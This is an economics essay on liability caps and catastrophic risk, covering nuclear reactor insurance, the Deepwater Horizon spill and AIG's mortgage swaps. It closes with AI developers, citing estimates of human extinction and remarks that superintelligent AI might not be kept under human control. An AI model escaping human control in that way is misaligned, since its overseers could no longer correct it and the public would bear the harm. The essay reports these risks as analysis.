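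The draft report that Hanson approved gives a 0.05 probability of core damage over ten years. That figure appears to cover all 94 reactors operating at the time, which works out to about 1 in 19,000 per reactor-year. Most core damage would do far less than $500 billion of harm. If one case in ten led to a disaster of that size, p would be about 1 in 190,000 and the missing cost would be $2.6 million a year.

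Some estimates are lower still. According to an NRC study of the Surry plant in Virginia, which the Congressional Budget Office used, an accident that started with a fault inside the plant and killed more than ten people would happen at most once in a million years. The same limit applies to a fire that led to more than 1,000 deaths.

The historical record is less reassuring. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years and have had two very large releases of radioactive material, at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union in 1986 and at Fukushima, or one per 10,000 reactor-years. Adding Three Mile Island gives three accidents with serious core damage, or one per 6,700 reactor-years. Counting the three Fukushima reactors separately raises the rate to one per 4,000.

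At the NRC's rate of 1 in 19,000, we would expect about one core-damage accident in 20,000 reactor-years, and the chance of three or more would be about 9 percent. The record is therefore some evidence against applying the American estimate to the whole world, though it is weaker evidence about American reactors.

People who distrust the record point out that two disasters are too few to estimate a rate precisely. Even if all reactors were identical, a 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 1 in 83,000 to 1 in 2,800. Reactors also differ in design, and regulators usually require changes after an accident. No US power plant uses Chernobyl's design, and the NRC imposed new safety measures after Fukushima, although it thought a similar accident was unlikely in the United States.

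On the other side, the models include only accidents that somebody has thought of, and a single event can make several safety systems fail together. In the example above, suppose a flood disables outside power and every backup generator once in 5,000 years. If the modellers had overlooked it, the true frequency of core damage would be five times their figure, even if the staff were still as likely to restore power in time. Ord and colleagues' argument about flawed calculations applies here too. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that a plant's model is badly wrong, and the probability of disaster in that case is 1 in 10,000, this alone adds one in a million to p.

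A rate of 1 in 10,000 is probably too high for an American reactor today, since it is based partly on a Soviet design and on plants built before many safety improvements. But it is a reasonable pessimistic case, and society still came out ahead at that rate in the example of an average reactor replaced by gas.

### Estimates of the subsidy

Critics call the cap a subsidy because owners don't have to insure against damages above it. Published estimates of its value differ by a factor of more than 30.

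Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated the subsidy from the liability cap at about $22 million per reactor-year in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit* (1990). Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes recalculated it in a 1998 comment on that paper and got about $2.3 million. In 2008, the Congressional Budget Office estimated it at about $600,000, less than 1 percent of the cost of a new reactor's electricity.

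The Budget Office took its probabilities from engineering models, while Dubin and Rothwell inferred theirs from the premiums insurers charged for limited cover. Premiums have the advantage of being real prices, but they reflect only the smaller losses, so anyone who uses them has to guess how quickly the probability falls as losses get larger.

Today's premiums show how much depends on that guess. Suppose the $1.1 million premium equals the expected cost of damages between $10 million and $500 million. That premium is consistent with expected damages between the cap and $500 billion of about $1 million a year if the chance of exceeding a given loss halves whenever the loss doubles, or about $33 million a year if it halves only when the loss quadruples. In practice, the premium also has to cover the insurers' expenses, so it is higher than the claims they expect.

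The Budget Office's expected cost of $600,000 a year doesn't match the accident it describes. A $500 billion accident that happens 3 times in 100 million years has an expected cost of $15,000 a year. An expected cost of $600,000 would require an annual probability of 1.2 in a million. The larger figure may include less severe accidents, but the office doesn't reconcile the two. It warns that its estimate is not precise, and adds that an expected cost ten times higher would still raise the cost of electricity by only about 1 percent.

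All these figures are estimates of expected harm. Full insurance would probably cost more, because insurers charge extra when they are unsure about a risk (Trout 2024, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*). Trout proposes a similar system of capped liability for AI developers and defends the nuclear one as a success.

### The defence of the cap

Without a cap, a reactor owner could still pay only what it had. Trout argues that a cap set well above the owner's assets, together with compulsory insurance, is therefore better than unlimited liability. Even when liability is unlimited, the guaranteed amount can be small. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, Japan sets no limit on what the owner of a large reactor owes, but requires only 120 billion yen (less than $1 billion) of insurance or other security. Germany also sets no limit and requires 2.5 billion euros. After Fukushima,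 the Japanese government had to provide financial support.

The cap may also do less damage to safety than critics think. Suppose an upgrade would cut the chance of a $500 billion accident from 1 in 100,000 a year to 1 in 200,000, saving the public an expected $2.5 million a year. Under the cap, an owner whose only reactor is worth $5 billion stands to lose the reactor and its $165.9 million contribution, so the upgrade would save it an expected $26,000 or so a year. If liability were unlimited and the owner had $20 billion in total, including the reactor, it could lose all $20 billion, and the upgrade would save it an expected $100,000 a year. Abolishing the cap would make the upgrade almost four times as valuable to the owner, but the owner's saving would still be only 4 percent of the public's.

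Victims might not gain much either. Once the reactor was lost, that owner would have at most $15 billion left to pay them, slightly less than the industry pays under the cap. They might also have to pursue their claims in several courts. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body that supports the Act, says the Act speeds up payment by sending all claims to a single federal court.

Trout also argues that insurers and fellow owners make reactors safer. Only one insurance pool, American Nuclear Insurers, sells the compulsory liability cover, so it can make demands without losing customers to a more lenient rival. Its engineers inspect plants and send the owners recommendations. Owners also inspect each other through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body. In one case Trout describes, a utility ignored the institute's warnings. The institute took the warnings to the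 utility's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

The second layer gives owners a financial reason to care about each other's plants. A company with ten reactors could owe up to $1.66 billion for an accident at a plant it had never run. Trout also credits the fear of losing public trust and the constant threat of stricter regulation, which would remain without the Act.

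This is better evidence for compulsory insurance and inspections than for the cap. Insurers limit their exposure by selling $500 million policies, and they could still do so if the owner's liability above that amount were unlimited. With only $500 million at stake, they also have little financial reason to care whether an accident costs $20 billion or $500 billion. NRC inspectors work at the same plants, so it is hard to know how much insurance contributed to the safety record.

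It is also unclear whether $500 million is the most private insurers could provide. The NRC requires owners to carry at least $1.06 billion in insurance to clean up their own sites, more than twice the first layer of cover for the public. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, similarly notes that the cover available for owners' own losses is far higher than the industry's stated maximum for damage to others.

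Trout expects that a cap much above $200 billion would mainly reduce the number of projects, without making firms more careful. Even if that is right, the US cap could rise a long way before reaching that level. If each reactor's owner had to contribute up to $1 billion after an accident, the cap would be about $95.5 billion. At an accident risk of 1 in a million per reactor-year, the expected cost would be only $95,000 a year for each reactor. But a company with 20 reactors could owe $20 billion for another company's accident. If that bankrupted it, victims would lose part of the promised cover. Smaller yearly payments would make bankruptcy less likely, but victims would have to wait even longer for their money.

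## The Deepwater Horizon oil spill

On 20 April 2010, a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. The explosion killed 11 workers and destroyed the drilling rig, the Deepwater Horizon. Oil poured into the sea for almost three months. US law capped the damages BP would owe, as it does for reactor owners, but BP waived the cap and could afford to pay tens of billions of dollars. W was therefore close to L, so a lack of assets cannot explain why BP took too little care.

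The well itself was probably a good bet for society as well as for BP. BP had found at least 50 million barrels of oil. If it expected to make $20 a barrel, G was $1 billion. Suppose that p was 1 in 10,000 and that W and L were both $65 billion, roughly what the spill cost BP. The private expected value is then 0.9999 × $1 billion − $6.5 million, or about $993 million. The expected value for society is the same if only BP gains from the oil, and higher if customers gain too. On these illustrative figures, BP had no reason to give up the well unless p was above 1 in 66, but it had a strong reason to spend money lowering p.

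### How the well blew out

President Obama set up the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling to find the causes. In January 2011 it blamed mistakes by BP and its two main contractors, Transocean, which owned and ran the rig, and Halliburton, which supplied the cement.

The oil lay more than 13,000 feet below the sea floor, under very high pressure. According to *The Macondo Well and the Blowout*, a chapter of the Commission's report, the crew held the oil back with drilling mud, a heavy fluid that fills the well and pushes down on the reservoir. If the mud is too light, oil and gas get in, and if it is too heavy, it cracks the rock and leaks away. On 9 April the rock cracked, and BP soon decided to stop short of its planned depth. The crew lined the well with steel pipe, and Halliburton pumped cement into the gap between the pipe and the rock to seal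 it.

The crew then began replacing the mud with seawater, which is much lighter, so that the rig could move on to its next job. The cement had not sealed the well. The crew misread a pressure test that should have revealed this, and then missed signs that oil and gas were rising. By the time BP capped the well on 15 July, nearly five million barrels had escaped according to MIT Sloan (2024), or more than four million according to the Commission.

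The Commission lists nine decisions that raised the risk. A safer alternative existed in every case. Seven of the decisions saved time, and the Commission could not tell whether the other two did. One decision concerned centralizers, devices that hold the pipe in the middle of the hole so that cement flows evenly around it. BP's design called for at least 16, but its supplier had only six of the preferred type. A Halliburton engineer used a computer model and found that six were probably too few, so BP flew out 15 more. BP's team distrusted the type that arrived because parts could slip or catch on other equipment, and fitting them would take 10 hours. John Guide, who led the team, objected on both grounds. BP used only the six, and one of its engineers wrote that it would "probably be fine".

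Halliburton had also tested the cement in its laboratory. Three of four tests showed that the mixture was unstable, and Halliburton may not have had the fourth result when it pumped the cement. BP then sent home a team of technicians who had been waiting on the rig to check the finished job.

The news organisation ProPublica reports that the Deepwater Horizon cost BP more than $500,000 a day to lease and more than $1 million a day to operate. At $1 million a day, the 10 hours needed to install the centralizers would have cost about $420,000.

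### The $75 million cap

Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, the operator of an offshore well owed at most $75 million per spill for damages such as lost income and harm to property and natural resources. The operator also had to pay the full cost of removing the oil, plus any government fines. The cap did not apply if the operator was grossly negligent, broke a federal safety regulation, or failed to report the spill or help clean it up. Victims could claim up to another $1 billion from a public fund, which the government financed with an 8-cent tax on each barrel of oil.

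BP waived the cap and set aside $20 billion for private claims. It probably gave up less than it seemed to, because a federal investigation later concluded that BP, Transocean and Halliburton had all broken safety regulations (EHS Today's *Deepwater Horizon* (2011)), and such violations can remove the cap. By 11 December 2010, the fund had paid victims more than $2.4 billion, or 32 times the cap.

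BP recorded charges of $40.9 billion for the accident in its *Annual Financial Report* for 2010, and its annual report for 2016 puts the total at $63 billion. BP's accounts for 2025 still have an entry for residual costs, so $65 billion is a reasonable round figure. The company could bear this partly because it earned so much. Its results for 2010 show a profit of $16.6 billion in 2009 and a loss of only $3.7 billion in the year of the spill. But BP later acknowledged that the accident could have threatened its existence, so its W was at most slightly above $65 billion.

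BP's payments do not quite equal L. They include fines and penalties, such as the $3.85 billion that BP recorded in 2012 for its settlement of federal criminal charges, which transfer money to other people but do not measure harm. They may also omit some damage to the sea that never led to a claim. The 11 deaths, at $14.1 million each, add about $155 million to L, which is twice the cap but hardly changes the total.

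### The value of a precaution

Suppose a precaution would remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of a blowout. The precaution is worth $7,500 to a firm that expects a blowout to cost it $75 million, and $6.5 million to one that expects it to cost $65 billion.

| What the firm expects to pay | Value of the precaution | Rig time this would buy |
|---|---|---|
| $75 million (capped damages only) | $7,500 | 11 minutes |
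| $500 million (everything a smaller operator owns) | $50,000 | 72 minutes |
| $10.1 billion (capped damages and a $10 billion clean-up) | $1 million | 1 day |
| $65 billion (about what BP paid) | $6.5 million | 6.5 days |

The first row is lower than any real operator's figure, because clean-up costs have no cap and the firm would also lose the well. Losing a well worth $1 billion adds $100,000 to every row.

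BP could deduct much of what it paid from its taxable profits, so its owners bore less than $65 billion. But a firm can also deduct what it spends on precautions. Because taxes lower the cost of both accidents and precautions, they affect a firm's decision to take precautions less than one might expect.

Spending 10 hours on the centralizers was worthwhile for a firm with $65 billion at stake if it reduced the chance of a blowout by at least 1 in 156,000. With $75 million at stake, the reduction had to be at least 1 in 180. The Commission was unsure how much each mistake contributed to the blowout, so the actual reduction is unknown. If Guide was right that the extra parts might come loose in the well, they could even have increased the risk. Still, 1 in 156,000 is so small a reduction that BP needed a good reason not to wait for better centralizers.

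### Why BP took the risk

The most likely explanation is that nobody making these decisions had a realistic idea of the chance of a blowout. If BP's engineers thought it was 1 in 10 million, removing that risk would have seemed worth only $6,500, even with $65 billion at stake. A firm protected by the cap would pay more than that to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk.

The Commission found no sign that anyone had formally analysed the risk of any of the nine decisions. BP changed its plan for closing the well several times in the last week, apparently without a formal review. Each company also kept information from the others. BP and Halliburton knew the cement job was difficult but for the most part did not tell the crew who had to test it.

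Transocean nearly had the same accident four months earlier. In December 2009, gas entered a well in the North Sea while a crew was replacing mud with seawater, after the well had passed the same kind of pressure test. The crew closed the well in time, but Transocean lost 11.2 days of work and more than £5 million. The company wrote a presentation and a warning about the incident, but says neither reached the Deepwater Horizon.

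BP's own record may have been falsely reassuring, because a drop in minor injuries is very weak evidence about the chance of a blowout. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, another chapter of the Commission's report, BP's rates of injuries and spills had fallen by about 75 percent since 1999, and its recent drilling record in the Gulf was reportedly excellent. But BP had also had several serious accidents elsewhere, including an explosion at its Texas City refinery in 2005 that killed 15 people. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, found that BP's managers measured and rewarded personal safety, such as avoiding falls and sprains, rather than the prevention of fires and explosions.

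BP seems to have made some risky choices more to avoid a different danger than to save money. After the rock cracked on 9 April, the engineers worried most about cracking it again. To keep the pressure down, they pumped the cement slowly and used little of it, which made a bad seal more likely. They also circulated only 350 barrels of mud through the well beforehand, when a full cleaning needed 2,760. They seem to have focused on the danger they had just met and given too little weight to a rarer, much worse one.

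The incentives of BP's staff are also part of the explanation. The federal investigation concluded that the companies paid employees according to how quickly, not how safely, they completed a well. An employee has far less to lose than the company. If a blowout would cost a manager $5 million in future earnings, a 1 in 10,000 chance of one has an expected cost of $500 to her and $6.5 million to the company. People on shore, whose own lives weren't at risk, made seven of the nine decisions.

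Such incentives can increase risk without anyone deliberately choosing danger. Oberon Houston, an engineer who had worked on one of BP's North Sea platforms, told the Commission that BP never asked people to cut corners but that its pursuit of lower costs often had that result. The Commission could not say whether anyone had knowingly chosen a riskier option because it was cheaper. But the federal investigators counted BP's attempts to save money or time among the causes of the blowout, according to The Independent's *Regulator pins responsibility for Gulf spill on BP but blame shared*.

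The company had a lot to lose, but its directors may have been as wrong about p as its engineers were. In that case, paying staff bonuses for speed would have looked to them like good management.

The cap is the weakest of the three explanations. The Commission attributes the nine decisions, not all of which were BP's, to bad management rather than to the cap, though it rightly argues that, in general, a cap far below the possible damage gives oil companies little reason to improve safety. BP also had little reason to count on the cap, which did not cover the clean-up and would not apply if the company broke a safety rule. Even a firm certain to pay only capped damages and a $10 billion clean-up should have been willing to pay for a day of rig time to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk.

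### Operators that cannot pay

The Commission thinks a smaller company drilling the same well might have gone bankrupt long before paying for all the damage. Operators only had to show that they could pay between $35 million and $150 million, depending on the size of the worst likely spill.

The best evidence on whether such companies are more careless comes from wells on land. A 2001 Texas law required oil and gas firms to buy insurance for damage beyond what they could pay themselves. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used state records to study the law's effects. Small firms produced less and did substantially less environmental damage. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Some expensive production, which may have done more harm than good, stopped.

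Boomhower could observe how small firms changed when the law made it harder for them to escape their debts through bankruptcy, as Shavell's model of the judgment-proof firm predicts. This is more convincing than simply comparing large and small firms, because small ones might own older wells or have less skilled staff. According to the American Economic Association, insurers based premiums partly on a driller's safety record, so the law also rewarded care directly.

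The study applies less well to deepwater drilling. Many of the firms it covers run only one or a few wells, and the typical danger is polluted groundwater (UCSD Economics' *Assistant Professor Judd Boomhower on Environmental Damage Regulation*), which costs far less than a blowout at sea. An insurer may also be able to judge the risk of an ordinary Texas well from past claims, but there have been few deepwater disasters to learn from.

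### The cap since 2010

The Commission recommended that Congress significantly raise the cap and require operators to prove they could pay more. Without that requirement, a higher cap would do little to deter a judgment-proof firm.

Opponents argued that insurers would stop covering offshore wells and that small companies would have to leave the Gulf. Supporters replied that a company should leave if nobody will insure the harm it might do. The Commission saw some merit on both sides. It suggested that small operators could partner with a richer firm or join a shared insurance pool, somewhat like the one for nuclear reactors. A pool can weaken each member's reason to be careful, but the Commission thought charging riskier companies higher premiums could fix this.

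Since then, the cap has risen only to keep up with inflation. In December 2014 the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), the agency that oversees offshore drilling, finalized an increase from $75 million to $133.65 million to reflect price rises since 1990. It raised the cap again in 2018, to $137.66 million, and noted in *Increase needed to keep pace with inflation* that this was the most it could do without a new law. In 2023 BOEM raised the cap to $167.8 million, about a quarter of 1 percent of what the spill cost BP. If an operator expects to pay only that much, removing a 1 in 10,000 risk of a spill is worth about $17,000 to it, roughly the cost of running a rig like the Deepwater Horizon for 24 minutes.

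## AIG's insurance on mortgage securities

Unlike BP, the insurance company AIG could not pay for its disaster. It nearly went bankrupt in September 2008, partly because one of its units had promised to cover losses on mortgage securities that the unit considered almost perfectly safe. If the unit was wrong, its staff, AIG's shareholders and the public stood to lose different amounts.

### How the swaps worked

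A credit default swap is a promise to cover someone else's loss on a bond. The buyer pays the seller a small fee every year. If the bond's issuer misses a payment, the seller pays the buyer the difference between the bond's face value and its current value. Otherwise, the seller keeps the fees and pays nothing.

*AIG in Hindsight* (McDonald and Paulson, 2015) reports that AIG had sold swaps on $527 billion of debt by the end of 2007. European banks had bought most of these to reduce the capital that regulators made them hold, and that part of the business lost very little. The dangerous part was $78 billion of cover on the top layers of collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs. To make a CDO, a bank pools many securities, often ones that depend on risky mortgages, and divides the income from them into layers. The bottom layer takes the first losses, and the top one loses nothing until the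 layers below it are gone.

AIG Financial Products, the unit that sold the swaps, relied on its parent's excellent credit rating. Gene Park, one of its managing directors, said nobody wants to buy disaster protection from a company that might not be around, according to *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report. He added that the unit looked for virtually riskless deals that paid a small premium. Insurers normally have to set money aside for possible claims, but swaps were not legally insurance, and the unit made no provision even for a fall in the value of what it had insured. Deregulation had also barred state insurance regulators from overseeing the swaps (Insurance Journal, 2011).

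The unit claimed to be 99.85 percent confident that it would never have to cover a loss, even in a recession as bad as the worst since the Second World War. On 9 August 2007 Joseph Cassano, who ran the unit, told investors that he could hardly imagine a reasonable scenario that would involve "losing one dollar in any of those transactions", as quoted by the Lowy Institute. Goldman Sachs, AIG's largest customer for this insurance, was already demanding more than $1 billion in collateral, money to hold in case AIG could not pay later. AIG handed over $450 million the day after Cassano's remark.

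### Staff, shareholders and the public

The subsidiary that ran the swap business put a share of its new earnings into a bonus pool, which Cassano divided at the end of each year. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that in later years his pay was sometimes double that of AIG's chief executive. He received more than $280 million over eight years, and AIG did not try to recover any of it when he left in 2008.

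Suppose AIG charged a tenth of 1 percent a year on the $78 billion for five years, or about $400 million in total. Staff get a quarter of this as bonuses, and shareholders get the rest. If AIG collapses, staff lose $500 million in future pay, and shareholders lose the company's equity, which was about $96 billion at the end of 2007. Let B be $1 billion, including gains to banks and borrowers, and let L be $1 trillion. Only the $78 billion and the $96 billion are real figures.

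| | Staff | Shareholders | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain if AIG survives | $100 million | G = $300 million | B = $1 billion |
| Loss if AIG collapses | $500 million | W = $96 billion | L = $1 trillion |
| Expected value if p is 0.15 percent | +$99 million | +$156 million | −$502 million |
| Expected value if p is 2 percent | +$88 million | −$1.6 billion | −$19 billion |
| Break-even probability | 1 in 6 | 1 in 321 | 1 in 1,001 |

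The unit was 99.85 percent confident of no losses, which leaves a 0.15 percent chance of a loss. At that probability, the swaps are a good bet for the staff and the shareholders but a bad one for society. This calculation treats any loss as fatal to AIG, so it overstates the chance of failure that the model implied. It also depends on a guess about L. If L were $500 billion, society would instead gain about $250 million. At a probability of 2 percent, the result is much less sensitive to such guesses. Shareholders lose heavily, society loses more, and the staff still come out ahead.

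BP's managers also had less to lose than their company, but the gap was wider at AIG because staff received yearly bonuses that they could keep whatever happened to the swaps later. The table understates this gap because it assumes that staff gain nothing if AIG collapses, when in practice they would already have several years of bonuses. If the risk of collapse is 2 percent a year, there is a 90 percent chance of five years without a collapse. During those years, a trader who sells underpriced insurance looks exactly like one who is good at choosing safe bonds.

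AIG could have held back the bonuses until the swaps expired. That would have given staff a reason to care about losses in later years, but they still could not have lost anything close to $96 billion.

Bonuses are probably not the whole explanation. Cassano said in 2010 that he had meant exactly what he told investors, according to Insurance Journal's *Financial Crisis Panel Hears from AIG’s Cassano, Goldman’s Lewis* (2010). In December 2005 his unit decided to stop selling this kind of swap, although it completed deals already under way. Someone who cared only about the next bonus would have kept selling. But AIG sold more than half of these swaps after the rating agencies had downgraded it twice in 2005. Maurice Greenberg, its former chief executive, told the inquiry that it would have been logical to cut back when AIG lost its top rating.

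### What the model left out

The 99.85 percent was the chance that AIG would never have to cover an actual loss on the securities. But AIG could run out of money without any such loss, because most of the contracts required it to hand over collateral if the market price of the insured securities fell far enough. A downgrade of AIG could increase the amount. McDonald and Paulson report that the threshold for Goldman Sachs was a 4 percent fall in price, as long as AIG kept a high rating. The Royal Bank of Scotland's contracts had no threshold.

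Suppose AIG insures $1 billion of securities with a 4 percent threshold, and their price falls by 10 percent. AIG must hand over $60 million, the part of the fall above the threshold, even if every homeowner is still paying the mortgage. If a downgrade then reduces the threshold to zero, AIG must immediately hand over another $40 million. Insurance rules forbade AIG's competitors, the specialist bond insurers, from paying anything before an actual loss.

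By 12 September 2008, AIG's customers had asked for $23.4 billion of collateral on the CDO swaps. Three days later all three rating agencies downgraded AIG, and the total rose to $32 billion. By 16 September AIG had handed over $22.4 billion and was $11.4 billion short.

Yet the insured securities had no recorded write-downs (permanent cuts in what they would repay) when a company set up by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York bought most of them a couple of months later. In a narrow sense, Cassano's prediction was still correct when AIG collapsed. But his unit had estimated the probability of the wrong event. The relevant p, the chance that falling prices and downgrades would exhaust AIG's cash, was much higher.

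The same fall in house prices was draining cash from another part of AIG. Its life insurers lent out their bonds in return for cash, which AIG had to repay at short notice when borrowers returned the bonds. Most securities lenders keep this cash in safe, short-term investments, but AIG put 65 percent of it into securities that depended on house prices or on people repaying their debts. On 15 September 2008 alone, borrowers took back $5.2 billion. The business lost about $21 billion that year, so even a perfect model of the swaps would not have covered a large part of the danger.

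The forecast of no losses was also wrong. Suppose a CDO contains ten mortgage securities, each with a 1 in 10 chance of failing, and its top layer loses money only if at least five fail. If the securities fail independently, the top layer has about a 1 in 600 chance of losing money, close to the unit's 0.15 percent. If all ten always fail together, the chance is 1 in 10. Banks and rating agencies had expected good loans in some parts of the country to offset losses in others, but borrowers defaulted in large numbers nationwide.

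By October 2014, 59 percent of the insured securities that McDonald and Paulson could follow had been written down, by a total of 12 percent of their original value. Cassano was still partly right about prices, because in late 2008 the securities sold for 47 percent of face value, much less than the later write-downs alone would justify.

AIG was slow to see even the fall in prices. Cassano's unit had to value 20,000 separate obligations, many of which rarely or never traded. Its valuation model replaced them with a smaller, imaginary pool of securities that failed independently of one another. In December 2007 AIG estimated its unrealised loss at $1.5 billion. The estimate would have been $5.9 billion without two adjustments that AIG did not mention to investors (Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, 2010). Less than three months later, AIG put the loss at $11.1 billion.

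### The rescue and who benefited

On 16 September 2008 the New York Fed began lending to AIG. The government's total commitment reached $182.3 billion. AIG lost $99.3 billion in 2008, more than all the equity it had at the start of the year.

An expected rescue limits W differently from bankruptcy. Lenders and customers can also lose money when a company fails, so they normally charge a risky company more or refuse to deal with it. If they expect the state to pay, they have less reason to do this, and the company can take larger risks at little extra cost. Sowerbutts and Zimmerman, in *Who benefits from the implicit subsidy to ‘too big to fail’ banks?*, compare the expectation of a rescue to free insurance for a bank's lenders.

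AIG's rescue did much more for its customers than for its old shareholders. By January 2011 the Treasury owned 92 percent of the company. The swap customers received about $17.7 billion more in collateral after the rescue began, and then $26.8 billion for the insured securities. McDonald and Paulson do not count the payment for the securities as a gift, because it was close to their market price at the time.

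It is less clear that the customers needed saving. If AIG had defaulted, the six banks with the largest shortfalls would have lost about $10 billion, and none would have lost more than a tenth of its equity. But if they had then restored their original ratio of equity to assets by selling assets, they would have sold about $312 billion worth. Sales on that scale could have pushed down prices and caused losses at other banks.

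Cassano apparently wasn't counting on a rescue. He said he expected no losses, and if he believed that, he had no reason to think about one.

### Why the government's profit does not settle the question

In December 2012 the Treasury Department announced in *Treasury Receives Payment From Its Final Sale of AIG Common Stock* that the government had recovered the full $182.3 billion and made a gain of $22.7 billion. The Fed made $17.7 billion and the Treasury $5 billion. In 2010, congressional analysts had expected a net loss of $36 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Former AIG exec defends his actions*. The Treasury argued that the rescue had helped to stop a financial panic and prevent a second Great Depression, and that AIG had repaid taxpayers.

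This is a strong defence of the rescue, but it does little to justify the swaps. In September 2008 the government had to choose between saving AIG and letting it fail. AIG had an earlier choice about whether to sell the swaps, and if it hadn't sold them, a rescue might not have been needed. The government deserves credit if it limited the damage, but selling the swaps was still a bad bet.

The profit was also only one possible outcome. Suppose the rescue had a 3 in 4 chance of earning $22.7 billion and a 1 in 4 chance of losing $100 billion. Taxpayers would have had an expected loss of about $8 billion, even though the rescue would probably have made a profit. Nobody knows the real odds, but the 2010 forecast suggests that a loss was a serious possibility.

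Most importantly, the government's account leaves out people who lost their jobs or income in the crisis. In *The $100 Billion Question* (2010), Andrew Haldane, then in charge of financial stability at the Bank of England, put the expected direct cost of the American bank bailouts at around $100 billion, less than 1 percent of a year's output. He estimated that world output in 2009 was $4 trillion lower than it would have been without the crisis. AIG caused only part of that loss, and nobody has measured how much. If its swaps caused 1 percent of it, their share was $40 billion, a hundred times the $400 million of fees in the example.

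### The subsidy to large banks

AIG was an insurer, but its exposure to property was similar to that of the biggest American banks. McDonald and Paulson put it at 24 percent of AIG's assets, counting the swaps, compared with 21 percent at Citigroup and 32 percent at Bank of America. Investors who expect the state to rescue such companies will lend to them at lower interest rates, a saving economists call an implicit subsidy.

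Haldane estimated the value of expected government support from credit ratings. Rating agencies give many banks one rating that assumes government support and a lower one that doesn't. He worked out how much more interest a bank would pay at the lower rating and applied the difference to the debts whose interest rates depend on ratings. For example, if expected support lowers the interest rate on $1 trillion of debt by half a percentage point, the bank saves $5 billion a year.

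On average, the top five banks in Haldane's global sample saved just under $60 billion a year between 2007 and 2009. The top five in Britain saved over £50 billion a year, about as much as British banks had earned annually before the crisis. At the exchange rates of the time, the British figure is larger, so the estimate depends heavily on which banks are in the sample. It also depends on the years, because the average gap between the two ratings grew from just over one notch in 2007 to more than three by 2009, after governments had shown that they would step in. In a later essay, quoted in Longreads' *The Bank of England’s Andrew Haldane on banking, risk*, Haldane wrote that the subsidy to global banks could reach a trillion dollars.

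Some analysts think such figures are too high. Brookings (2016) objected that Congress's question to its auditors about the subsidy left out several offsetting factors and so inflated the answer. Economists also don't know exactly who gets the subsidy. Sowerbutts and Zimmerman think most of it goes to the banks' owners and staff, but say this needs more research.

Haldane used the subsidy partly because he thought it unfair to blame banks for all the lost output when reckless borrowers shared responsibility. He also calculated that, assuming one crisis every 20 years, a tax charging banks for the whole loss would exceed $1.5 trillion a year, more than the largest global banks' total market value of about $1.2 trillion.

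## Companies developing advanced AI

The AIG unit that sold the swaps thought them almost perfectly safe, whereas some of the people who build advanced AI think their product could kill everyone. In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, filed an S-1, the document an American company must publish before selling shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". For such a firm, p may be thousands of times larger than one in a million, and B may also be enormous.

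### What a developer can gain and lose

Anthropic took in more than $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $4.6 billion the year before (NDTV, *IPO-Bound Anthropic Warns Of 'Existential Risks To Humanity'*). Its operating income in the second quarter was $1 billion. It had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of the year (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*), but this loss came from revaluing the company's notes as its share price rose, and cash flow was positive (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

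The company's value is unconfirmed until its shares trade. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* gives an expected valuation above $1 trillion, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* says it could be $2 trillion. If investors are right, W is at least $1 trillion. Nearly all of that is a bet on future profits, since the company would need 250 years to earn $1 trillion in operating income at its second-quarter rate.

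Suppose a new generation of models has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. With L at $80 quadrillion, as in the base example, society's expected loss is $800 trillion, or about seven years of world output. A firm worth $1 trillion has an expected loss of only $10 billion. That is more than the $4 billion it would earn in a year at the second-quarter rate, so the firm should turn the risk down if those earnings are all it stands to gain. But if the new models would raise its value by a tenth, G is $100 billion and the private expected value is $89 billion.

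| Probability of catastrophe | Firm's expected value | Society's expected loss | B needed for society to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | +$100 billion | $80 billion | $80 billion |
| 0.1 percent | +$99 billion | $80 trillion | $80 trillion |
| 1 percent | +$89 billion | $800 trillion | $808 trillion |
| 5 percent | +$45 billion | $4 quadrillion | $4.2 quadrillion |
| 10 percent | −$10 billion | $8 quadrillion | $8.9 quadrillion |

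At 10 percent, the bet is bad even for the shareholders. Some people inside the industry think the risk is at least that high.

### Estimates of the probability

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reports estimates of the chance of human extinction ranging from 0 percent, by the AI scientist Yann LeCun, to almost 100 percent, by Eliezer Yudkowsky. It cites research finding that AI experts fall into two camps, those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent.

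In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10 percent. Axios reports that he also said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligent AI under human control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Elon Musk, who runs a rival developer, has given estimates as high as 20 percent.

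Some people read Hubinger's statement as marketing, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful. This is hard to rule out, but people outside the companies give similar figures, including Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 and warned of the danger. Axios reports his estimate as 10 to 20 percent, while Growiec and Prettner report it as about 50 percent, so even one person's estimate can be hard to establish.

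Surveys depend less on any one person's motives. Jones cites one, led by Katja Grace and published in 2024, of more than 2,500 researchers whose work had appeared in leading AI outlets. The median estimate of existential risk, which can include outcomes in which people survive but never recover, was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the mean estimate in February 2025 was a 9 percent chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about 8 percentage points. Forecasters there have little reason to give a high number, because nobody would be left to score their forecasts if they were right.

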